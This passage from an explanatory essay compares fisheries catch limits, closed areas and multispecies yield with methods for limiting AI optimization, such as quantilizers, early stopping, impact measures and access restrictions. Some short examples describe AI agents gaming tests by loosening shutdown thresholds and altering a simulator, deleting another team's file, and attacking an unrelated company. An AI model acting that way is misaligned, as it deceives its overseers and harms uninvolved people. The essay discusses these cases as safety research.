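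But fishing one species less can put others at risk. Rindorf, Dichmont and colleagues, in *Food for thought* (2017), proposed "pretty good multispecies yield". They start with the combinations of fishing rates that give at least 95% of MSY for each stock, then remove any that carry too high a risk to the ecosystem. For North Sea cod, this narrows the range from 0.22–0.49 to 0.28–0.32. Below 0.28, the more abundant cod eat too many of their own young and put prey stocks at risk. Above 0.32, there are too few cod to control haddock and other mid-sized predators, which then eat more forage fish.

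Actual fishing mortality was 0.39 for cod and 0.24 for haddock, but the food-web model called for less cod fishing and more haddock fishing. Boats catch the two species together, so they couldn't achieve the recommended combination without more selective gear. According to the paper, each additional objective also shrinks the set of acceptable combinations, until none may be left.

A margin wide enough to protect the weakest species in a mixed fishery can greatly reduce the total catch. Rindorf and colleagues cite estimates that keeping every species below its F_MSY would forgo more than half the potential seafood production in several trawl fisheries, including those of the North Sea and the US West Coast. The loss of profit may be smaller.

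Even so, a general reduction in fishing helps species that have no limits of their own. At the time of the study, nobody had defined fishing limits to protect the slow-growing bycatch species, seabed animals and porpoises that the cod and haddock fisheries affect. Moving both target stocks into the recommended area would have cut fishing pressure by at least 45% from its 2000 level. This would have greatly reduced the harm to these animals, unless boats switched to more damaging gear.

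### The Bering Sea ceiling

The North Pacific Fishery Management Council has kept a margin of this kind since 1982, when it replaced separate yield targets for Bering Sea groundfish with a combined range of 1.4 to 2.0 million tonnes that still applies. NOAA Fisheries' *Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands Optimum Yield Range for Groundfish Species* (2024) traces the range to average catches from 1968 to 1977, so it was not calculated from what seals or the seabed could withstand.

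The ceiling now holds the fleet well below what the single-species assessments would allow. According to PolicyRisk's *Fish Caps for 2026*, the proposed acceptable biological catches for all the stocks in 2026 totaled 3,188,585 tonnes, while the proposed catch limits totaled 1,999,999 tonnes, or 37% less. The council must choose which stocks to fish more lightly, since a larger pollock limit leaves less room for cod or flatfish.

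NOAA Fisheries credits the ceiling with steadier catches and an extra buffer against overfishing. It also cites a 2020 study by Holsman and colleagues, who projected that the spawning stocks of all the fished species would decline without the ceiling. The agency's main criticism is that managers can't adjust the range to new data, because it has been part of a statute since 2005. The range also covers only groundfish.

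A fixed ceiling also leaves a thinner buffer when stocks shrink and need it most, because the same 2 million tonnes is then a larger share of them. Managers relied partly on an existing buffer when they left the 2026 pollock limit almost unchanged. Each stock therefore still needs its own limit.

### Europe's ranges around F_MSY

The European Union built flexibility into its fishing plans by replacing single F_MSY values with ranges. According to the European Commission's *First report on the implementation of the multiannual plans* (2024), fishing anywhere in the range must reduce the long-term yield by no more than 5% and meet the same 5% safety rule for the spawning stock. The safety rule cuts off the upper end of the range where fishing would be too risky.

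Ministers have used both ends of the range. For 2020 they set the Celtic Sea haddock limit in the lower part to reduce unavoidable bycatch of cod and whiting, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)406* (2024). Off the Iberian Peninsula, southern hake was the choke species in a fishery that also catches anglerfish and megrim, so ministers set its limit in the upper part for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to let boats use more of their other quotas. The hake stock was in good condition, and the upper range is more often safe for large fish such as hake. But ministers still used the flexibility to allow more fishing of the species whose quota was limiting the fleet.

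The campaign group FishSec (2016) objected to the ranges in the first such plan, for the Baltic Sea, because they allowed fishing above F_MSY, which it argued EU law treats as an upper limit. *Evaluation of the Baltic Sea Multiannual Plan Regulation* (Jansen, Hamza and Goma, 2025) reports that the plan helped reduce fishing pressure but didn't restore key stocks to sustainable levels. Warming, pollution and falling salinity have also harmed Baltic fish, so the ranges weren't necessarily to blame. Still, the result shows that modest restraint may not be enough once a stock is in serious trouble.

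### Limiting how hard an AI system optimizes

Cross and colleagues recommend AI designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as everything a competent person might do in its position, and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

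With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes each action in the top 1% a hundred times as often as the person would, and never takes the rest. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it can't grow by more than that factor either:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If one ordinary action in a million is a disaster, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions. A maximizer would choose the disastrous action every time if it had the highest score. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including those nobody has listed, which is also the main reason to leave a margin in fishing. Choosing the best of n sampled answers gives a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. The guarantee is weak at n = 60,000,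 the most that Gao and colleagues tried.

The guarantee depends on ordinary behaviour being reasonably safe. It also weakens over long tasks if the agent applies the method to each step separately. With q = 0.1, a sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a good model of the plans people ordinarily follow.

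Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from a policy that people already trust, and penalize the system for moving away from it. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true objective in the situations that arise under the trusted policy. Let D measure how far the new policy changes how often those situations arise (the square root of the chi-squared divergence). With both gains in standard deviations,

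true gain ≥ (proxy gain − D√(1 − ρ²)) / ρ

For ρ = 0.8, improvement is guaranteed only if the proxy gain is more than 0.6D. A system that changes its behavior a lot for a small gain in its score may be making things worse. Developers usually penalize changes in the probability of each individual action, but Laidlaw and colleagues got better results in four realistic settings by penalizing changes in the situations those actions lead to.

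Early stopping ends training before the proxy reaches its maximum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) treats the proxy and the true objective as directions and assumes that the designer knows the largest possible angle between them. Training is safe while its direction stays close enough to the proxy's. For instance, if the two objectives are at most 45° apart, training should stop once its direction is 45° or more from the proxy's.

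In the earlier example of catch and seabirds, the proxy counts only catch and the true objective counts both equally, so the angle between them is 45°. Starting from (6, 6), the optimizer raises catch without losing birds until it reaches (8, 6). Beyond that it would have to turn 53° away from the proxy, so it stops, with a true value of 14 out of a possible 14.1. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10°, the optimizer would continue to about (9.8, 1.7), where the true value is 11.6, below the starting value of 12.

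Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result called Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information the designer can supply about what people want, some proxy, optimized at some level of pressure, does better than the status quo. In their energy-grid example, the designer rewards an agent for having few outages and passing safety simulations. A weaker optimizer might only fix some bugs, but at full strength the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

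The theorem is encouraging because it shows that restraint can leave a system useful as well as safe. But it proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It gives no way to find them, and a developer's actual proxy might not be one that works.

### Finding the stopping point

In best-of-n sampling, where quality follows a curve like Schaefer's, stopping 20% short of the best distance still gives 96% of the possible improvement. The difficulty is finding the best distance. Fisheries managers can estimate F_MSY from surveys and decades of catches, though they are sometimes wrong by a factor of two. An AI developer can estimate the best distance only with a trusted measure of quality, such as careful human judgements on a sample of answers. This works for problems the judges can see, but if nobody is measuring a harm, the developer has no curve on which to find the peak.

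Stopping short of the maximum may also sacrifice more for a coding agent than for a fishery. In the catch and seabirds example, the trade-off is gradual, so giving up 1% of the maximum catch leaves 1.4 units of birds instead of none. A coding agent's work often either passes a test or fails it, so an agent that stops slightly short may get no credit.

Competition makes it harder to stop short of the maximum. The Bering Sea ceiling applies to every boat. NOAA Fisheries thinks it works partly because Alaska has one state government and one council, and most of the fish stay in US waters. But an AI developer that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

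Early stopping has an advantage over a catch limit, because a skipper can evade the limit by landing fish illegally, while a system in training normally has no control over when training ends. But early stopping limits only training. Marklund and colleagues note the worry that a system may keep pursuing outcomes after its developers freeze and deploy it, and they leave open when such systems are safe.

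Restraint also does little to prevent harm that takes hardly any optimization. The agent that deleted another team's file from a shared cache didn't need an elaborate plan, and people clearing disk space sometimes make the same mistake. If deleting such a file is something people ordinarily do, a quantilizer may do it more often than a person would, because the deletion frees so much space. The file needs its own protection, as does a shark species that can't withstand even light fishing.

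## Reserving food for predators and closing areas to fishing

Managers can protect seabirds without managing them directly, either by leaving enough of their food in the water or by keeping fishing boats away from the places where they feed. Both methods can also help species that nobody has listed, because the reserved food is available to any predator that eats it and a closed area shelters whatever lives there.

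### Krill in the Southern Ocean

Antarctic krill are shrimp-like animals that whales, seals, penguins and fish eat. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), made up of 26 countries and the European Union, manages the fishery under the 1980 convention. Hill, Atkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Is current management of the Antarctic krill fishery in the Atlantic sector*, explain how it calculates a catch limit for the main fishing region:

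1. Decide how much krill must remain. After 20 years of simulated fishing, the median spawning stock must be at least 75% of its unfished level. The chance of it ever falling to 20% must be no more than 10%.
2. Estimate the unfished biomass. Four ships surveyed the region in 2000 and found 60.3 million tonnes.
3. Find the highest harvest rate that meets both conditions in the simulations, which is 9.3% of the unfished biomass a year.
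4. Multiply the two, which gives 5.61 million tonnes.

Single-species theory would let the stock fall to about 50% of its unfished size, and a ban on fishing would leave it at 100%. Hill and colleagues call 75% "an arbitrary but conservative midpoint". In Schaefer's model, a stock at that level still yields three quarters of the maximum catch. But none of the four steps includes penguins or whales, so the extra krill is left in place of an estimate of what they need.

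CCAMLR has never let the fleet take 5.61 million tonnes, because taking it all from one place could do harm. Until members agree on how to spread out the catch, a "trigger level" limits it to 620,000 tonnes, about 1% of the biomass in 2000. Officials calculated that figure in 1991 by adding up the largest past catch in each of four subareas, so, like the Bering Sea ceiling, it is based on past catches rather than on what predators need.

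From 2009 a second measure limited the catch in each subarea, with at most 155,000 tonnes from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. Members failed to renew it in 2024. The catch near the Peninsula rose from 164,641 tonnes in 2024 to 359,266 in 2025, according to CCAMLR, and the whole fishery reached the trigger level for the first time. It closed in August, almost 5,000 tonnes over that level. Oceanographic's *Krill or be qrilled* explains that boats report their catch every five days and caught more than expected in the last few days. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the fishery reached the trigger level again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the season's end.

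The loss of the subarea limits weakens the best evidence that predators are safe. Hill and colleagues describe a model that estimated the risk of fishing reducing each of 34 predator populations by a quarter. With catches at the trigger level and the subarea limits in force, the risk was between 1% and 12% for six populations and negligible for most of the others. With catches below about 400,000 tonnes, it was negligible for all 34. The 2025 catch was far larger than that and much more concentrated than the model assumed. Based on Hill and colleagues' deliberately low estimates of local krill from 1996 to 2011, a catch as large as 2025's would have removed an average of about 13% of the krill near the Peninsula each year, compared with the 9.3% considered safe under the rule.

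The FAO's 2026 report nevertheless called Antarctic management a global benchmark. Blue Marine Foundation's *A false benchmark* (2026), an open letter from conservation groups and scientists, objects that the catch limit rests on a survey from 2000, that whales are recovering and need more krill, and that boats now crowd into feeding grounds. The age of the survey probably matters least. The Fish Site reports that a 2019 survey found about 63 million tonnes of krill, which would barely change the limit. The complaint about crowding is much stronger. CCAMLR's own Scientific Committee called the concentration of fishing in 2025 "not precautionary".

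Norway proposed raising the krill catch limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes (Mongabay, *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules*, 2025). In 2026, Norway and China promoted larger catches alongside a new protected area (De Augustinis, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*, 2026). The October 2026 meeting agreed on neither new fishing rules nor new protected areas (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). The trigger level therefore remains, but no rule spreads out the catch.

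### Menhaden and striped bass

On the US East Coast, the rule for Atlantic menhaden starts from a predator. Menhaden are small, oily fish that factories turn into meal and oil and that other fishers use as bait. In 2020 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission adopted reference points for menhaden that depend on striped bass, a popular sport fish. Its scientists used an Ecosim model of menhaden, striped bass and four other fish species, and ran it with many combinations of fishing rates. They then chose two values of menhaden fishing mortality:

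- The target, 0.19, was the highest rate at which striped bass would still reach their own biomass target.
- The limit, 0.57, was the highest rate at which striped bass would stay at their minimum acceptable biomass.

Both assume that anglers fish striped bass at the target rate. If anglers take more, leaving menhaden in the water can't make up for the extra catch.

Of the predators in the model, striped bass were the most sensitive to menhaden, so a rule that leaves enough food for them should also leave enough for the others. It may not leave enough for ospreys, which the model omits. Ospreys have bred poorly in parts of Chesapeake Bay, and conservation groups blame the menhaden fleet, but the cause is disputed. A separate cap limits the factory fleet's catch inside the bay to 51,000 tonnes, and in late 2025 the commission began considering cutting it by up to half. The choice of bass is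 also questionable, because they mostly eat menhaden much smaller than those the fleet catches.

In 2025 scientists lowered their estimate of menhaden's natural mortality, and their estimate of the stock fell by more than a third. To have an even chance of staying within the fishing target, the commission would have had to cut the catch limit by more than half. It cut the limit by 20%, from 233,550 tonnes to 186,840 for 2026. The reference points made the effect of fishing on predators explicit, but they didn't require the commission to limit the catch accordingly.

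### Inside and outside a closed area

Closing an area to fishing doesn't require knowing what eats what. In the best-known synthesis of the effects, published in 2009, Sarah Lester and colleagues combined studies of 124 reserves that ban all fishing. On average, the biomass of the plants and animals studied was 446% higher in reserves than in comparable fished areas or the same areas before protection. Individuals were also 28% larger and more than twice as numerous per unit area, and there were 21% more species. These averages cover very different places, and some reserves showed no benefit.

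Fish and larvae also leave reserves, which can help fishers outside. In 2022 Sarah Medoff and colleagues reported that catch rates for yellowfin tuna rose by 54% near the boundary of a vast reserve off Hawaii after it was expanded. This result is encouraging, but catch rates were a poor guide to how many northern cod there were.

Boats that lose one fishing ground usually move to another, where the added damage can cancel the benefit of the closure. Suppose trawling keeps seabed life at 75% of its natural level across a fishing ground. Managers close half of it, and all the boats move to the other half. Seabed life in the closed half recovers to 100%. The open half gets twice as many passes, so by the formula for trawling damage it loses twice as much and falls to 50%. The average is still 75%, even though a survey comparing the two halves would show twice as much seabed life in the closed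 one.

Displacement can also make things worse. For example, one pass a year with a trawl might halve the life on a patch of seabed, and two passes might remove all of it. A favourite patch that gets four passes a year would already be bare. If managers close it and the boats instead make one pass over each of four untouched patches, one patch recovers fully but four lose half their life, a net loss of one patch. If managers instead close a patch that gets one pass a year, and that pass moves to the bare patch, half a patch is gained with no further damage. So confining trawling to ground that is already damaged can be better than closing the most damaged places.

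In 2001, managers closed a large area of the North Sea for about ten weeks to protect spawning cod. Dinmore and colleagues (2003) found that beam trawlers moved to other grounds, including some they had hardly trawled before, and concluded that repeating such closures could do more harm than good to seabed animals.

Zeller and Pauly recommend closing 20% to 30% of each habitat and shrinking the fleet at the same time, so that fishing effort doesn't build up in the areas left open. They reject the objection that reserves merely concentrate fishing, because it treats closures as the only measure. Their answer is fair where governments do both. The catch limit also has to come down when part of a stock is closed to fishing, or boats will take the same tonnage from fewer fish.

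### The sandeel closure

The UK has closed waters to fishing to reserve food for seabirds. Puffins and kittiwakes feed their chicks sandeels, which are small fish. In March 2024 the British and Scottish governments banned sandeel fishing in the English part of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters. EU boats, mostly Danish, held nearly all of the sandeel quota, and the EU took the UK to arbitration under their post-Brexit trade agreement.

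Some local evidence supported a ban. A smaller area off eastern Scotland has been closed since 2000, and Frederiksen and colleagues (2004) found that kittiwakes nearby had bred less successfully while boats were fishing there. Warmer water also harmed the kittiwakes, and a closure could not prevent that.

The tribunal ruled in spring 2025. The EU had challenged the ecosystem model behind the ban, but the tribunal accepted that the UK had relied on the best available scientific advice. It also considered whether ministers had weighed the expected benefits against the costs to EU fleets, which had a right of full access to British waters until mid-2026. It found no breach over the Scottish closure, but held that ministers had not properly considered the right of access when they closed English waters, so the UK had broken the agreement. The ruling did not require the UK to reopen the fishery.

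Closed areas suit sandeels because the adults rarely travel far from their sandbanks. But managers set sandeel catch limits by zone, and some zones straddle the border between British and EU waters. If the British side of a zone is closed and the limit isn't lowered, boats can take the full catch from the EU side.

### Holding everything else still

AI researchers have studied an idealized version of both methods, in which a system may pursue its objective but must leave everything else as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why this would work. Suppose a proxy omits some attributes but scores the others exactly as the principal would, given the starting levels of the omitted ones. If the omitted attributes stay at those levels, true utility depends only on the attributes in the proxy. The proxy then equals true utility (their Proposition 2), so any gain in the proxy is a real gain.

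In the earlier example of catch and seabirds, an optimizer that starts at (6, 6) and must keep 6 units of birds can raise the catch to 8. True value then ends at 14, compared with 10 without the restriction. But the restriction also preserves earlier damage. If the optimizer starts at (9.8, 2), where the fleet has already driven out most of the birds, it can do nothing, and true value stays at 11.8 although 14.1 is possible.

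Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Impact measures are attempts to do this without listing the attributes.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalizes a system for putting possible states of the world out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

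R measures how easily the system could get from one state to another, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (immediately). The baseline is the state the designer compares the current state with. If an action puts 60 of 100 possible states permanently out of reach and leaves the rest as easy to reach as before, the penalty is about 0.6. In the gridworld with the box, the penalty made the agent take the longer route, because a box in a corner can never be moved back.

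Nobody can average over every state of the real world. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2019, instead uses a small set of auxiliary goals:

penalty = average over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

Q_i is how well the system could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s. In the shared build cache example, one auxiliary goal might be to build the other team's program. If deleting their file lowers the achievable score on that goal from 10 to 4, the deletion adds 6 to the sum before averaging. The measure also penalizes increases in achievable scores, which discourages a system from acquiring abilities that its task doesn't need.

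In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where careless agents destroy living patterns. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to reduce the damage substantially while the agent still did its task. The menhaden rule relies on a similar assumption, that protecting one well-chosen predator will protect others. Ospreys show how that assumption can fail, and a random auxiliary goal could also leave something unprotected.

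Work since 2025 has mostly built these ideas into larger designs. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi ranks a version of attainable utility preservation below obedience and honesty but above the task itself, so that no task reward can outweigh it. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should increase people's ability to pursue a wide range of goals, instead of only preserving its own ability to do so. Both proposals are mainly theoretical, and the experimental evidence for impact measures still comes largely from small simulated worlds.

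### Compared with what?

Like every impact measure, the krill rule needs a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the system began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had acted up to now but did nothing at the present step.

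A system that uses the starting state as its baseline has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody would eat it. Krill managers could face a similar problem. CCAMLR used the biomass in 2000 as a stand-in for the unfished state because krill catches had always been small. But whalers had removed most of the great whales long before then, so the ecosystem was not untouched. Whales eat more krill as they recover, and a system told to keep krill at the 2000 level would count that recovery as damage and might have a reason to prevent it.

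A fixed baseline can also be impossible to maintain. CCAMLR (2025) notes that krill numbers vary so much that the chance of falling below 20% may exceed 10% even without fishing.

Using an inaction baseline avoids blaming a system for what others do, but it requires a good model of a world that never existed. Fisheries scientists already use such a baseline for Pacific bigeye tuna, comparing the current stock with the one that would exist without fishing. But predators need food whatever causes a shortage, as penguins need krill. When warming shrinks a stock, the baseline falls too, so the fleet's share of the damage can look acceptable while predators starve.

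The inaction baseline caused a different problem in AI tests. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive, but it gives the system no reason to repair damage it has done. Zeller and Pauly describe a human version of this problem, the "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people don't recognize losses that happened before they can remember.

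A designer could use both the inaction baseline, to judge what the system caused, and a fixed floor, to protect what must survive regardless. The krill rule's 20% condition is such a floor, although managers apply it in simulations rather than to the actual krill population.

### Keeping an AI system out

Denying an AI system access to files, networks or data is the closest equivalent to closing an area to fishing. It doesn't require an impact measure or a list of what could go wrong. An agent that can't write to another team's folder can't delete any file there, whether or not anyone knew the file was important.

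Developers can also close off areas of knowledge to a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained poor at the subject even after extensive further training on it, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

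Restricting an agent can displace harm too. If an agent has to free 9,000 megabytes and one team's folder is off limits, it may delete something from another team's folder instead. Denying access to everything except what the task needs works better, much as confining trawlers to ground they already use protects the rest of the seabed. But an agent that can reach less can do less, and someone has to weigh that drawback, as the sandeel tribunal required of ministers.

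Boundaries also have to be enforced. A vessel-tracking system can detect a skipper who enters a closed area, and the skipper can't redesign the system. Boundaries on AI systems may be harder to enforce. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reached a company that had nothing to do with their task, and a more capable system might find gaps that its developers don't know about.

Even a perfectly enforced closure protects animals only while they are inside it. A closed sandbank protects sandeels well because they stay there, but a small reserve does little for an oceanic whitetip shark that swims out of it. Cutting off an AI system's network access has a similar limit, because much of what AI systems produce is meant to be used elsewhere. The system can still write code that someone runs on another machine or give advice that someone follows, so its developers would have to check that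 output by other means.

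## Putting more species into the objective

If fishing harms sharks and seabirds because the objective leaves them out, managers could try adding them. Scientists would then have to predict how fishing one species will change the others, and somebody would have to decide how much each species is worth. Doing only one of these can backfire. The anchovy manager with the better food-web model fished harder because the objective counted only anchovy. A manager who values every species can still wipe some out if the predictions are wrong.

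### Three meanings of multispecies MSY

The usual way to widen the target is multispecies MSY, the largest lasting catch from several interacting stocks. Suppose a prey stock B and a predator stock P, both in millions of tonnes, grow each year by

prey: B(0.4 − 0.4B − P)

predators: P(0.1 + 0.1B − P)

The predators turn a tenth of the prey they eat into new predators, and they also have other food. Without fishing, the stocks settle at 600,000 tonnes of prey and 160,000 tonnes of predators. The "maximum" catch then depends on what managers maximize:

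| Goal | Prey caught (tonnes a year) | Predators caught (tonnes a year) | Predators left (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total catch | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fishing rate for each stock | 71,000 | 4,700 | 61,000 |
| Best size for each stock | 68,000 | 5,000 | 71,000 |

The largest total catch requires removing the predators, since they eat ten tonnes of prey for every tonne they gain. In the second row, each fleet fishes one species at the rate that gives it the largest catch, taking the other fleet's rate as given. In the third, each manager picks the best size for one stock, taking the size of the other as given. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

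All three goals include the predators, but only as catch, and the first counts a tonne of predator the same as a tonne of prey. If predators sold for more than about 3.3 times as much per tonne as prey, maximizing the value of the catch would leave some predators alive. At five times the price, it would leave about 26,000 tonnes. Adding up tonnes therefore already means choosing weights. Global Seafood Alliance's *Managing fisheries for maximum nutrient yield* describes counting the nutrients in the catch instead.

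Moffitt, Punt and colleagues (2015), in *Moving towards ecosystem-based fisheries management*, compared several definitions in a simple model loosely based on Bering Sea pollock and the cod that eat them. The largest total catch required the heaviest cod fishing, to spare the pollock. They remark that this kind of calculation often produces the answer "eliminate the predator to harvest the prey". When they required both stocks to stay above 35% of their unfished size, the result was close to that of the definition most like current single-species practice.

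### Ten plans and 37 food webs

Real managers would have to find these maximums with an imperfect model. Farcas and Rossberg (2014), in *Maximum sustainable yield from interacting fish stocks in an uncertain world*, tested how well that works. They combined the three goals in the table with three ways of pursuing them:

- hold each stock's fishing mortality at a fixed target
- hold each stock's size at a fixed target, and change the fishing mortality as needed
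- set no fixed target, and let fishing mortality rise and fall with the size of the stocks

The tenth plan imitated current EU practice, with single-species fishing rates that ignore interactions.

Farcas and Rossberg tried the plans on 37 simulated food webs, each with about 2,000 species, of which 9 to 38 were fish. A computer built each web by adding species one at a time and removing those that died out. The simulated managers didn't know the web's true equations, so they fitted a multispecies version of Schaefer's model to it. They fished by that model for 50 years, then refitted it, for 32 rounds in all. Farcas and Rossberg scored each plan by its average catch over the last eight rounds, as a share of the largest total catch a computer search could find.

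| Plan | Catch, share of maximum | Fish species surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Single-species fishing rates | 52% | 63% |
| Largest total catch, fixed rates | 34% | 47% |
| Largest total catch, fixed sizes | 57% | 46% |
| The same, with cautious targets | 85% | 70% |
| The same, with cautious targets and a floor | 86% | 92% |
| Best rate for each stock, fixed sizes, cautious targets | 73% | 78% |
| Best rate for each stock, no fixed targets | 72% | 89% |

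Managers who aimed for the largest total catch with fixed fishing rates did much worse than managers who ignored interactions between species. They caught less fish and lost more species, even though they had the wider objective and the more complete model. Even at the true maximum catch, which no manager could find, only 72% of the fish species survived, compared with 97% without fishing, so better prediction wouldn't have saved the rest.

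The floor in the table is a rule against deliberately reducing any stock below 10% of its unfished size. It raised survival from 70% to 92%, and the tiny change in catch was within the noise.

### Why small errors move the optimum

Farcas and Rossberg blame structural instability, meaning that a small change in fishing or in the environment can cause a large change in the stocks. Suppose two species compete for nearly the same food. The first grows by B₁(1 − B₁ − 0.95B₂) each year, and the second by the same formula with B₁ and B₂ swapped. The largest total catch comes from fishing both at a mortality of 0.5, which leaves each stock at about 0.26. If managers set the first species' rate 5% too high, at 0.525, that species eventually dies out and its competitor takes its place. If they instead aim for a stock size and get that target wrong by 5%, they lose less than 0.1% of the catch and both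 species survive.

In this example the total catch falls by only 2.5% when the first species disappears, so a manager watching the total might not notice. With 20 or more interacting fish species, such errors can add up to the large losses in the table.

The cautious targets pull the plan towards the current stock sizes. For a single stock, the target is a weighted average of the model's optimum and the current size. For several stocks, the pull is strongest where the model is least reliable. In the two-competitor example, a moderate setting moves the combined size of the stocks 80% of the way to the model's optimum, but moves the balance between them only 9% of the way. Laidlaw and colleagues follow similar reasoning when they penalize an AI system for moving away from a trusted policy.

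Unlike real managers, the simulated managers knew the exact size of every stock. Holding a stock at a target size is much harder when the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two. The simulations also left out bycatch and natural variation between good and bad years. The plans may therefore rank differently in real fisheries, though trusting a slightly wrong model would probably still do damage. Farcas and Rossberg recommend holding stocks at fixed sizes based on the best fishing rate for each stock, partly because fleets would agree to this more easily than to maximizing the total catch, which requires some fleets to give up fish so that others can catch more.

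### One ceiling and many floors

A manager can also account for the whole system without predicting every interaction. *The art of ecosystem-based fishery management* (Fogarty, 2014) proposes a ceiling on the combined catch, based on how much the ecosystem can produce, and a minimum level for each species. Scientists can estimate the ceiling by treating all the fish as one stock, or from the amount of plant plankton at the base of the food web.

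Simulations of Georges Bank, off New England, and the Gulf of Alaska support leaving a margin below that ceiling. Fogarty reports that taking the largest total catch caused about 40% of the species to collapse, and that taking 90% of that catch reduced the share to 10% or less. The species still in trouble were the slow-growing ones, so the ceiling has to be combined with the floors.

Link's *System-level optimal yield* reports that estimates of MSY for a whole system average about 25% less than the sum of its single-stock MSYs. Link compares a group of stocks to an investment portfolio, in which the total varies less than its parts. As real-world evidence, the paper compares Alaska, which caps its groundfish catch, with New England, which manages stock by stock. Fewer than 5% of Alaskan stocks were overfished, compared with 30–35% in New England.

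That contrast is weak evidence for the ceiling. Link acknowledges that Alaska has a younger fishery with fewer people in it, adopted catch limits earlier, and depends heavily on one abundant species, pollock. New England relied for years on limiting fishing effort instead of catch. Any of these could explain much of the gap.

### Balanced harvest

In 2012 Serge Garcia and colleagues proposed a more radical way to include every species, called balanced harvest. It would spread moderate fishing over the widest possible range of species and sizes, in proportion to how productive each is, so that the ecosystem keeps its natural mix. Fleets would catch more small fish, including the young of large species. Supporters expect larger catches and less disruption to the ecosystem, because predators would otherwise eat many of those young fish.

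*A critique of the balanced harvesting approach to fishing* (Froese, Walters, Pauly, Holt and colleagues, 2015) rejects both claims. It argues that the supporting models greatly exaggerate how far natural deaths fall when fishing rises. It also notes that medieval fishers took North Sea cod mostly 80 to 120 centimetres long for centuries, with no sign that the fish were getting smaller. After the mid-1960s, boats caught cod from about 30 centimetres upwards and removed over 45% of the fish each year, and the stock collapsed.

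Supporters could fairly reply that removing 45% a year isn't moderate, so the North Sea case shows the effects of overfishing more than those of balanced harvest. Other modellers also dispute that the assumptions were unrealistic. The practical objection is harder to answer. Froese and colleagues point out that managers would need to know the productivity of every species at every size, and fleets would need gear selective enough to match it. Garcia and colleagues themselves conceded in 2015 that the engineering challenges were significant.

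Balanced harvest also raises the question of what to value. Holt, Pauly and Froese (2016) argue in *Balanced harvesting* that it is incompatible with the missions of major international institutions. Pauly and Froese later described it as fishing everything "from zooplankton to birds and whales" at its maximum sustainable yield level. Supporters want to preserve the proportions of the ecosystem, but someone who thinks people shouldn't hunt whales at all won't accept a whale quota just because it is proportionate.

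### How much data a wider objective needs

Pauly and Froese call many attempts at ecosystem-based management "overly data-hungry" and suspect that the models used have too many parameters. They instead suggest the same target as for single stocks, about 60% of unfished biomass, with forage fish kept above that level. This approach doesn't require modeling which species eat which.

Defenders of models that include more species had already answered the general complaint that such models are too complicated and need too much data. Moffitt and colleagues note that multispecies models can use data that agencies already collect, and that records of what fish eat exist for Alaska, the Baltic, the Barents Sea and the Northwest Atlantic. Fogarty adds that simple models often forecast better than complicated ones, and that catch records and satellite measurements of plankton are widely available.

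Which side is right depends on the model. A model that treats all the fish as one stock has two parameters. For 22 species, separate Schaefer models have 44 in total, and the multispecies version has 506, because each species has a growth rate and an interaction term with every species, including itself. The defenders' answer is convincing for a system-wide ceiling but much less so for a separate optimum for each interacting species. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2026) lists comparing multispecies and single-species strategies as a possible use of its food-web model.

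### Several rewards at once

AI developers widen an objective by scoring several attributes separately and adding the scores:

total reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × relevance

In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues trained language models with three such rewards, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Raising the weight on relevance produced shorter answers that left out more information, so the weights determined the trade-off, as the price of predators did.

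Equal weights may not give rewards equal influence. Suppose a model's answers differ by about 0.1 in accuracy score and by about 1 in readability score. With equal weights, training will mostly improve readability, because readability accounts for most of the variation in the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara et al., 2025) reports that a common training method could raise one reward at the expense of the others for this kind of reason. Its method rescales each reward by how much it varies, which gives the rewards equal influence. But equal influence is also a choice of weights, and people may care far more about accuracy than readability.

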